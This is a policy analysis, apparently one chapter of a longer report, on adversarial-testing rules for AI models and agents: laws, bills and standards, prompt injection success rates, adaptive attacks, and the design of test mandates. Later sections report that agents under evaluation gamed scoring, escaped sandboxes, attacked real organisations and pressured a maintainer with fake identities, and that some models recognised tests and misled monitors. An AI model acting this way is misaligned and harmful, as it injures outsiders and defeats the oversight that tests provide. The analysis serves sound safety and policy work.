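Most testing duties in AI law apply only to the few companies that develop the most capable models, so the law is unlikely to cover enough companies for researchers to measure an effect on breaches. Many of these duties also concern a different danger from the one penetration testers look for.

Much of what AI policy calls testing measures a model's capabilities. For example, testers might check whether a model can break into a simulated company network, because criminals could use one that can. Adversarial testing instead checks whether an attacker could subvert the model itself. A model too weak to hack anything may still send a customer's file to a stranger who asks in the right way. AI developers also use "red teaming" for anything from an afternoon of hostile questions to months of expert work, so the term doesn't imply that anyone checked whether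 defenders would notice an attack.

It also matters whether a rule covers the model or the AI agent built on it. An AI agent is a model with tools, credentials or permissions that let it act as well as answer. A company could connect a thoroughly tested model to its payroll system with no limit on payments, and a test of the model alone would not reveal the mistake.

### The US order of October 2023

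In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 calculations to give the government safety information, including the results of their red-team tests. Probably no model had reached that threshold at the time. The order set no testing schedule and did not require companies to fix the problems they found.

The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but never finalised them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The government does not seem to have published any of the test results, so it is hard to tell whether the duty improved anything.

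### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's duty has lasted longer. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those trained with more than 10^25 calculations or designated by the European Commission (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). Their developers must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", and reduce the risks they find. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply.

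The details are in a Code of Practice from July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. Under the Code, testers must try as hard as realistic attackers would to get dangerous behaviour out of the model. They must give the model tools like those it is expected to have in use, and guard against it hiding its abilities during the test. For their most capable models, developers must update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, unless little has changed.

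Independent outsiders must normally take part in the evaluation. A developer is exempt from this requirement if it has already shown a similar model to be safe enough, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. The second exemption could become important, because there are probably few experts who can test the most capable AI models.

### What the EU can enforce since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, covering, among other things, how they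 allow independent testing. It does not seem to have fined anyone yet.

It is unclear how far these powers apply to models still in development. The Commission told Soares that the duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher, pointed out that the AI Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market", and that there is no consensus on how the powers apply before release. The question matters because several of the security incidents that alarmed lawmakers in 2026 happened while developers were testing their models. In one case from May, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a report the Act required.

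EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to amend the Act and postpone its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. These rules were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendments left Article 55 in place.

The delay matters for agents because the high-risk rules are the part of the Act that covers deployed systems most closely. The Act has no separate category for agents. If a company builds an agent on another company's model, Nannini and colleagues explain, the Act treats the model and the agent separately and sets separate duties for each. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that answers customers and issues refunds usually isn't. The main duty under the Act for the customer service agent is to tell people they are dealing with AI, even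 if a customer could trick it into refunding a purchase that never happened.

The high-risk rules require systems to resist attacks such as poisoned training data, but they do not specify who should attack a system to test it, or how often. European standards bodies are still writing the technical details. Nannini and colleagues cite a report in which the Future Society, a think tank, predicted that these standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". They go further, arguing that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace.

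A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require software makers to test their products' security regularly from December 2027. It may cover some agents that the high-risk rules miss, but it doesn't set a testing interval either.

### Published promises in California and New York

California's law on the most capable models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, report certain incidents and disclose information about their risk assessments, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Neither sets a minimum amount of adversarial testing.

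Under SB 53, however, a developer must follow the framework it publishes. If a company writes that outside experts will attack each new model for four weeks, then releases one after four days of testing, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A promise of only "appropriate testing" would leave little to enforce. The law makes precise promises more credible but gives a cautious company a reason not to make them.

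The reporting duty has gaps too. Under California's SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers would not count, although it might have to be reported on other grounds. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

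New York's new oversight office will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which already requires financial companies to conduct yearly penetration tests. The department therefore has experience with the kind of mandate that the RAISE Act lacks.

Other states may follow. In May 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed a bill on the transparency and accountability of the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court, but Wilson Sonsini notes that these laws remain in force until a legislature or court changes them.

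### Voluntary tests in the United States and Britain

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary testing. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, allows developers to submit models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release (King & Spalding, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, 2026). The tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). They would not necessarily show whether an attacker could take over an agent that uses the model.

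The White House finished the framework for these tests by its deadline of 1 August. But it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

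Some secrecy is reasonable, since developers could prepare for a published test and criminals could learn from it. But the NRC also keeps its assumptions about attackers secret, and it has still published how often the attackers succeeded in its tests. A similar count for AI models would let outsiders see whether the tests find any problems.

There are also doubts about independence. Mills cites a November Associated Press report that staff at the government centre responsible for the reviews had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

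Britain's tests are voluntary too. The government's AI Security Institute gets access to recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended this system in evidence to Parliament but did not rule out legislation. The government had not committed to a law by August.

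Lawmakers could wait, since three leading developers already cooperate, but without a law those developers could stop and others may never start. A law would also have to specify whether the institute tests only the model or an agent with tools, credentials and network access. In one set of tests that July, the institute gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. That is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but it reveals little about how well the safeguards protect ordinary customers.

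### Bills that would require access or audits

Several bills in the US Congress would turn these invitations into requirements. The strictest, proposed by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal in September 2025, would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until it met safety criteria in a programme run by the Energy Department, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The FDA has similar power over medical devices.

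Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would require less. At least 21 days before release, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model, including the files needed to run it. Operators of critical infrastructure could use a secure test site to see how the model might affect their own systems. The NSA would then send the developer non-binding guidance. King & Spalding note that the bill does not make release depend on the NSA finishing its tests, or specify what happens if the tests take longer than 21 days. The attack phase of a European bank test must last at least 12 weeks, four times as long.

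A developer that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available. The bill sets no maximum, but the minimum might not deter a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, which takes in about $27 million a day.

In July 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, says that GAO would report every year on whether the auditors remained independent of the companies they audit, and that developers would have 72 hours to report a loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. GAO's reports could expose the kind of conflict of interest found in Gujarat, but they would not change who chooses and pays the auditor.

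Australia's proposed law would require developers of the most capable models to allow independent evaluations and report incidents to the government quickly. Mills reports that the law had not passed by 11 November 2026 and that Australia had not specified which testing methods would be acceptable.

### Two US bills on agents

Two other bills deal with agents directly. Warner published a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill covers agents that act for consumers on large online platforms, for example by shopping or managing accounts. It would require their providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and protect users' data.

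The June text of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* lets providers register by vouching for themselves. The FTC or an independent certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, so an agent could apparently operate for months before anyone checked it. The FTC could recognise certification bodies that publish standards and carry out "periodic assessments", but would not have to. The text does not require these assessments to include an attack.

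To keep certifiers independent, the draft would also bar them from getting most of their revenue from a single agent provider or platform. But a certifier that got 10% of its revenue from each of ten clients would easily pass, even though all ten could leave for a more lenient competitor, as Gujarat's factories could.

A certified provider would be presumed to have met its duties unless the FTC showed otherwise. This would protect careful providers from being judged in hindsight, as merchants are after a card breach, but it would also make a certificate from a lenient certifier more valuable.

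The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced in September 2026, would direct NIST to write standards for organisations that use agents. The standards would explain how to list every agent on a network, verify who built it, monitor it and cut off its access, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Monitoring would include detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent follows them.

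NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would also cover how to evaluate an agent's security, according to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal contractors would face pressure to meet them, which could be considerable because the government buys from many software companies. Whether that pressure led to adversarial testing would depend on what NIST wrote. A list of agents is a useful start because organisations can't test agents they don't know about, but they could keep a complete list without doing any adversarial testing.

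None of these US bills appears to have passed either chamber. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any that have not become law by then will lapse unless their sponsors reintroduce them.

### Private standards and insurers

Private organisations have acted faster on agents. In late 2025 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published EN 304 223, a security standard for AI models and systems. According to Woolslayer's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (2026), developers must test a system's security before release, and the organisation that operates it is expected to test it again before deployment. The tests should include attempts to manipulate the system or extract sensitive information. Major updates count as new releases and require new tests.

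ETSI encourages companies to use independent testers. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells such tests and would benefit if the standard became a common requirement. The standard isn't law, but regulators and customers could refer to it, much as the card brands used contracts to make a private standard compulsory.

In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched AIUC-1, a certification specifically for agents. It calls for outside experts to test an agent at least every three months, including with prompt injection, and the certificate lasts a year. As in the card industry, vendors pay for their own certification. But an insurer that has to pay when a certified agent fails has a reason to want honest tests, which a card industry assessor mostly lacks. It is too early to know whether that reason outweighs the wish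 to sell more certificates and policies.

Wilson Sonsini reports that some other insurers have begun adding "AI Security Riders" to cyber insurance policies, which require documented evidence of adversarial red teaming before they will provide cover. Insurers can set this condition without new legislation. But if they accept any report labeled "red teaming", regardless of its quality, customers can buy the cheapest one.

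### Model or deployed agent

The main laws, bills and standards settle the six decisions as follows.

| Rule | Scope | Who tests | When | Realism | Repair | Who sees results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 55 and Code of Practice | Model, with expected tools | Developer, normally with outsiders | Before release, then as risks change | Must match realistic attackers | Must reduce risks | AI Office |
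| EU high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Deployed system, including some agents | Mostly the provider | Before sale | Not specified | Must meet the rules before sale | Authorities on request |
| California and New York laws | Model | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides | As its framework promises | Public, in summary |
| US voluntary framework | Model | Government | Up to 30 days before release | Secret | Voluntary | Government |
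| British voluntary tests | Model, sometimes with tools | AI Security Institute | Before release | Varies | Voluntary | Institute and developer |
| Secure AI Development Act (bill) | Model | NSA and infrastructure operators | From 21 days before release | May include operators' systems | Voluntary | NSA |
| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Deployed consumer agent | FTC or certifier | After registration, then periodically | Certifier decides | Provider can lose registration | Not specified |
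| Stop Rogue AI Act (bill) | Deployed agents | Left to NIST | Left to NIST | Left to NIST | Left to NIST | Left to NIST |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Model and deployed system | Developer and operator | Before release and deployment, and after major updates | Includes manipulation | Updates where possible | Not specified |
| AIUC-1 | Deployed agent | Outside experts | Every 3 months | Includes prompt injection | Can affect the certificate | Certifying auditor |

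The testing duties already in force cover models, while most of the rules for deployed agents exist only as bills, have been delayed or are voluntary. A bank that builds an agent on a tested model may therefore have no AI-specific duty to run adversarial tests on the finished agent, although its existing duties under financial law may still apply.

AIUC-1 is the only one of these rules with a fixed testing interval in months, but even three months can be too long for a product that changes quickly. If a vendor switched to a new model every month and tested only once a quarter, two of every three versions would go untested. ETSI's rule would require testing those versions only if the vendor classed them as major updates, which leaves the same loophole as "significant change" in the older standards.

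## How testing an AI agent differs from testing a network

Replacing an agent's model can make an old test result useless, and so can changing the other things an attacker can target.

### What the tester attacks

Suppose an online shop builds an agent that answers customers' emails and issues refunds. A tester can attack the model, which reads text and chooses the next step, or the shop's instructions, which might limit refunds to purchases listed in the order database. The tester can also attack the agent's tools for searching that database, sending email and moving money, or the permissions that limit those tools, for example to refunds of up to $200. The tester can also attack through the material the agent reads, including every email a stranger sends to the shop.

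A conventional network has something similar to most of these, but it treats incoming text differently. A mail server stores an email without following any instructions in it, unless the server has a bug. A model receives both the shop's instructions and the stranger's email as text, and it can't always reliably tell instructions from information. An attacker may therefore not need to break in, because prompt injection can work through an ordinary email.

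*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a month-long public competition in spring 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, with simulated tools. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. People who chatted with the agent directly succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while those who planted instructions in material the agent would read succeeded in 27.1%. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, where direct chat succeeded in 4.2% of sessions and planted instructions in 36.8%.

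Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. Unlike a mistake in one shop's website, an attack on a popular model may endanger every company that has built an agent on it.

### One model, different results

Test results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show how much the outcome depends on the agent built around the model. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A company that read only the coding result could wrongly conclude that the model was safe to operate an office computer.

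The surrounding system can also make a model much safer. OpenAI measured how often one of its models tried to compromise computer infrastructure during a hacking exercise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. The exercise did not involve prompt injection, but it is another case where testing only the bare model would have greatly overstated this risk in the product.

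Permissions determine how much harm a successful attack does. If a fake complaint fools an agent that can only draft refunds, staff can reject the draft, but if the agent can pay refunds itself, the shop loses the money. A new tool can also invalidate an old test. If the shop lets its agent open attachments, attackers can hide instructions in them, which no earlier test covered, even though the model hasn't changed.

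A model update is harder to assess than most software updates. Engineers can list the files that changed in a payment system and concentrate their tests there, but retraining a model can change its behaviour anywhere, and nobody can list the changes. Newer models are also not reliably safer. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection. Zou and colleagues had found little correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack.

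### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, an attacker who makes k attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Attack success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | More than 99.9% |

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, someone who sends the shop 100 emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one fraudulent refund. Repetition matters more here than on a network. A password that fails once will usually fail again, but a model's output varies, so the same email may fail nine times and work the tenth.

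The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. The 62,000 successes in the 2025 competition were about 3.4% of all attempts, but the researchers counted by session and reported an overall success rate of 12.7%.

The same arithmetic limits what a clean test can show. If a tester makes 300 attempts and all of them fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 1%. A 1% rate would still produce 300 straight failures about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). An attacker with 100 attempts could therefore still have up to a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To reduce that chance to 1%, the shop would need a success rate of about 0.01% per attempt, and showing this with the same confidence would take roughly 30,000 attempts without a success.

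Retests have the same problem. The card industry requires testers to repeat an attack after a repair, which works well for a firewall. But suppose an email fools an agent one time in five. If the shop changes the agent's instructions and the tester sends the email once more, the attack will fail 80% of the time even if the change did nothing. The tester would have to send the email 14 times without success to bring the chance of a false pass below 5%. Even then, a slightly different email might fool the agent.

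Real results do not follow the formula exactly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. They were lower probably because some scenarios were much harder than others, and attackers who had failed 50 times in a hard one would probably keep failing. The formula can therefore overstate the danger from someone who keeps trying the same sort of attack.

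### Attackers who learn from failure

A determined attacker changes methods. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers). The original publications reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers designed attacks for each defence and kept adjusting them based on the results. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

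Against two of the defences, a standard set of old attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a competition with over 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, including those where the old attacks had all failed.

These figures are for a very capable attacker. The researchers assumed plentiful computing power, gave some attacks access to the model's inner workings, and tested each defence separately, whereas a company might combine several. They tested whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it would be for a criminal to break it, so the 90% figure doesn't predict how the shop's agent would fare.

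Still, the results suggest that both calculations above are optimistic. A measured rate of 1%, or a run of 300 clean attempts, applies only to the kinds of attack the tester tried. If an attacker finds an approach that works half the time, two attempts give a 75% chance of success, and the tester's 300 failures with other approaches are irrelevant.

More recent models show the same pattern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with automated jailbreaks on 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks, including almost all of those that disguised a request in a fixed way. Most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's answers. The study covered harmful answers rather than hijacked agents, but it suggests that a test made up of last year's attacks would score these models far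 too highly.

### Prompt injection rates in 2026

Developers report some of their own test results in system cards, long documents published with a new model. These results improved in 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July. When Opus 5 worked as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

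That is a very good result, but the data don't fully support the headline. If each scenario counts as one independent attempt, 129 failed attacks show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 2.3%. At that upper limit, an attacker would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The true rate may be much lower, and several attempts per scenario would tighten the limit. The result also applies only to Anthropic's browser software, so another company's agent would need its own test.

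In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it included. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared when tested without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products. A company that switched from Opus 5 could therefore become better protected against hidden instructions in a web page but less protected against its own dishonest users.

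### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Anthropic looks for this by examining a model's internal activity during automated audits of its behaviour. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the readings linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three models released earlier in 2026.

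The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. That is a serious gap, because a 43% rate could mean that the model behaved much better in those tests, slightly better, or even worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges part of the uncertainty, listing among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

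In older kinds of test, secrecy can keep the people being tested from realizing it. A European bank keeps its defenders from learning about a threat-led test, and they see mostly ordinary work while it runs. Keeping the date secret would not help much with an AI agent, because the agent reads the test material itself and may recognize the test from an invented company name or an unusually tidy inbox.

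An agent's ability to recognise a test casts more doubt on clean results than on the weaknesses a test finds. If a tester gets the shop's agent to pay a false refund, the shop has found a weakness whether or not the agent recognised the test. If the agent resists every attack, it may have done so partly because it recognised the test, in which case the result is weaker evidence of how it behaves in normal use. A scheduled test can therefore still be a good way to find weaknesses while becoming a poor basis for a certificate.

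### Tests that reached real systems

A model can also behave worse because it treats a situation as a test. In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents under test had attacked real organisations or people. All three were measuring how well models could hack, so the agents' role in the tests was attacker rather than target. But anyone who tests an agent with working tools, or uses one as a tester, faces some of the same risks.

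OpenAI's case was the largest. In July its agents were working on a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some exploited previously unknown flaws in the software that supplied their tools, reached the internet, and left one another messages on a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

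An early warning came in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI later found that monitors it already used elsewhere, but had not switched on for these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

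After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests. In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In four others, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

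Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. An event that rare would probably not appear in a test of a few hundred runs, but a developer that does hundreds of thousands of runs should expect to see it.

Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had believed they were in a simulation. In September it revised that view. When it reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

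Anthropic ran into the recognition problem when it tested newer models. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted this way only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic could not tell what they would have done on the real internet.

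### AISI's 122 runs

The British incident happened in late July, when AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases people's vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had prevented harm.

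In the July tests, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so the conditions were far from ordinary use. None of the agents had to escape from anything. In some runs, a mistake in the task led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training. A business therefore can't use the rate of 10 in 122 to estimate how often its own agent would misbehave. But the mistake in the task doesn't fully explain the results, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

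AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. They relied on general network monitoring because the evaluation itself had no monitoring.

### Safety rules for the test itself

Older mandates already include such precautions. For example, mock attacks on nuclear plants use lasers and blanks, and European bank tests can be suspended. Equivalent precautions for AI agents would have to cover what happened in the AI incidents.

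The limits on an agent have to be technical, and someone has to check them. Anthropic's models were told in writing that there was no internet access, but there was. The written scope also matters, and none of Anthropic's prompts specified which systems the models could attack. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. AISI says it will now have to justify such access each time.

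Agents also need a legitimate way to give up. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI now trains its models to report a broken or impossible task and stop. AISI now checks that each task has a permitted solution.

Someone has to watch the test while it runs and have the authority to end it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, the staff on call let the evaluation continue.

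These precautions make tests less realistic. A human attacker has the internet, so an agent without it may look less dangerous than it is. AISI is building finer network controls, hoping to keep most of the realism. The shop can compromise more easily by testing its agent on a copy of its systems, where a false refund goes to a dummy account and emails go only to the testers.

### AI agents as testers

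A small team working by hand can't practically run a test that needs 30,000 attempts. A competition can bring in more people. The 2025 competition offered $171,800 in prizes, or about ten cents per attempt, but it took a month and nearly 2,000 volunteers, and few companies could attract that many people every time they changed a tool. An AI agent can write an attack, read the response and try again around the clock. The 2026 jailbreak study used this method to generate hundreds of thousands of attempts.

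AI agents can also attack ordinary networks. In the university network experiment by Lin and colleagues, one version of the AI tester cost about $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. At those prices, the budget for one human test a year would buy an AI test of the same length every 3.6 months. If each AI test were independent of the others and as good as the average professional's, the expected exposure in the earlier example would fall from 82 months to about 27.

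The assumption of equal skill is becoming easier to accept. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (February 2026) found that AI teams working alone understood the outline of a realistic challenge but often failed to act on the details. By July, OpenAI's agents were finding previously unknown flaws in commercial software and combining them to break into a real company. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Mythos 5.2 is better still at finding flaws and, in controlled tests, tries to escape its test environment less often. OpenAI is investing in using its own models to continuously attack its internal barriers.

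Independence is the weaker assumption, because an AI agent, like a scanner, may miss the same flaws every time. The AI tester in the university experiment struggled with graphical interfaces, so running it more often would have done little to find flaws that appear only there. Human testers still add variety. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues called human attackers the most effective source of attacks tailored to a particular defence. Automated attackers have improved since then, but a company that replaced every human test with an AI one would be assuming that AI testers no longer have blind spots.

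AI reviewers can miss things too. Anthropic's first search for incidents relied on an AI agent, which overlooked a group of transcripts containing a fourth break-in. Anthropic also found that one kind of AI monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. A tester that judges an attack by reading the target's explanation could make the same mistake, so it is safer to check what actually happened, such as whether money moved.

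Making many attempts also produces many apparent successes, and someone has to confirm them. The jailbreak study counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed, and Nasr and colleagues checked theirs by hand. Even when the count is correct, the shop may still have to decide which results are failures. An AI tester can record that the agent refunded $150 for a broken lamp without a photograph, but only the shop knows whether it wanted to allow that.

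## What a testing rule for AI agents should borrow

Only the shop using an AI agent to pay refunds knows which refunds it wants paid, so a testing rule must first require the shop to write down its limits. Testers can then count any payment outside those limits as a failure. Most of the other provisions can come from older mandates, with changes for software that can treat a stranger's email as instructions and whose behavior may change from month to month.

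### Voluntary or compulsory tests

There is a reasonable case for keeping tests voluntary at first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by 13 writers for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in ineffective policies, while a late one leaves people exposed to serious risks. The report supports a middle course like California's SB 53, in which developers choose their own precautions and disclose the evidence for the government to verify. It calls the law a first step and says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

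Other groups think disclosure achieves little without outside checks. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases. That seems plausible, because an official can't tell from a company's website whether the company kept its promises.

The White House has moved further towards voluntary testing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord under which each company would have an independent auditor assess its internal controls (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Companies can start on this without waiting for Congress and change their methods whenever they need to. But Trump called the accord only "morally binding",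 and its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Two weeks earlier, 20 organisations had argued in a letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026) that audits must be mandatory and independent, because voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow.

The older mandates suggest starting with a voluntary period that has a fixed end. The British and Dutch central banks developed their methods on volunteers before the tests became compulsory. FedRAMP's inbox test shows why the end date matters, since nearly every cloud service replied once it could lose its certification for not replying. Illinois has chosen something similar for AI developers. Its governor signed the bill in July 2026, but developers don't have to undergo yearly audits until January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

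The Illinois audit will not cover the refund agent, because it applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and to risks such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Whoever writes a rule for deployed agents will therefore need to make the six decisions separately.

| Decision | Best precedent | Worst precedent | Provision for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
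| Scope | Nuclear target sets | Target's paper boundary around its card systems | Everything the agent can do or read |
| Timing | Card tests after significant change | One test before a medical device goes on sale | After listed changes, and at least yearly |
| Tester | Gujarat's assigned auditors | Card scanners that merchants choose | Assigned by the regulator and paid from a pool |
| Realism | European threat-led tests | Card scans that repeat the same probes | Goals from real attacks, with methods left to testers |
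| Repair | Cloud deadlines and card retests | Airport weaknesses without an owner | Quick containment, then repair and retest |
| Results | Yearly counts of nuclear drills lost | Confidential card reports | Full report to the regulator, fixed public summary |

### Scope set by permissions

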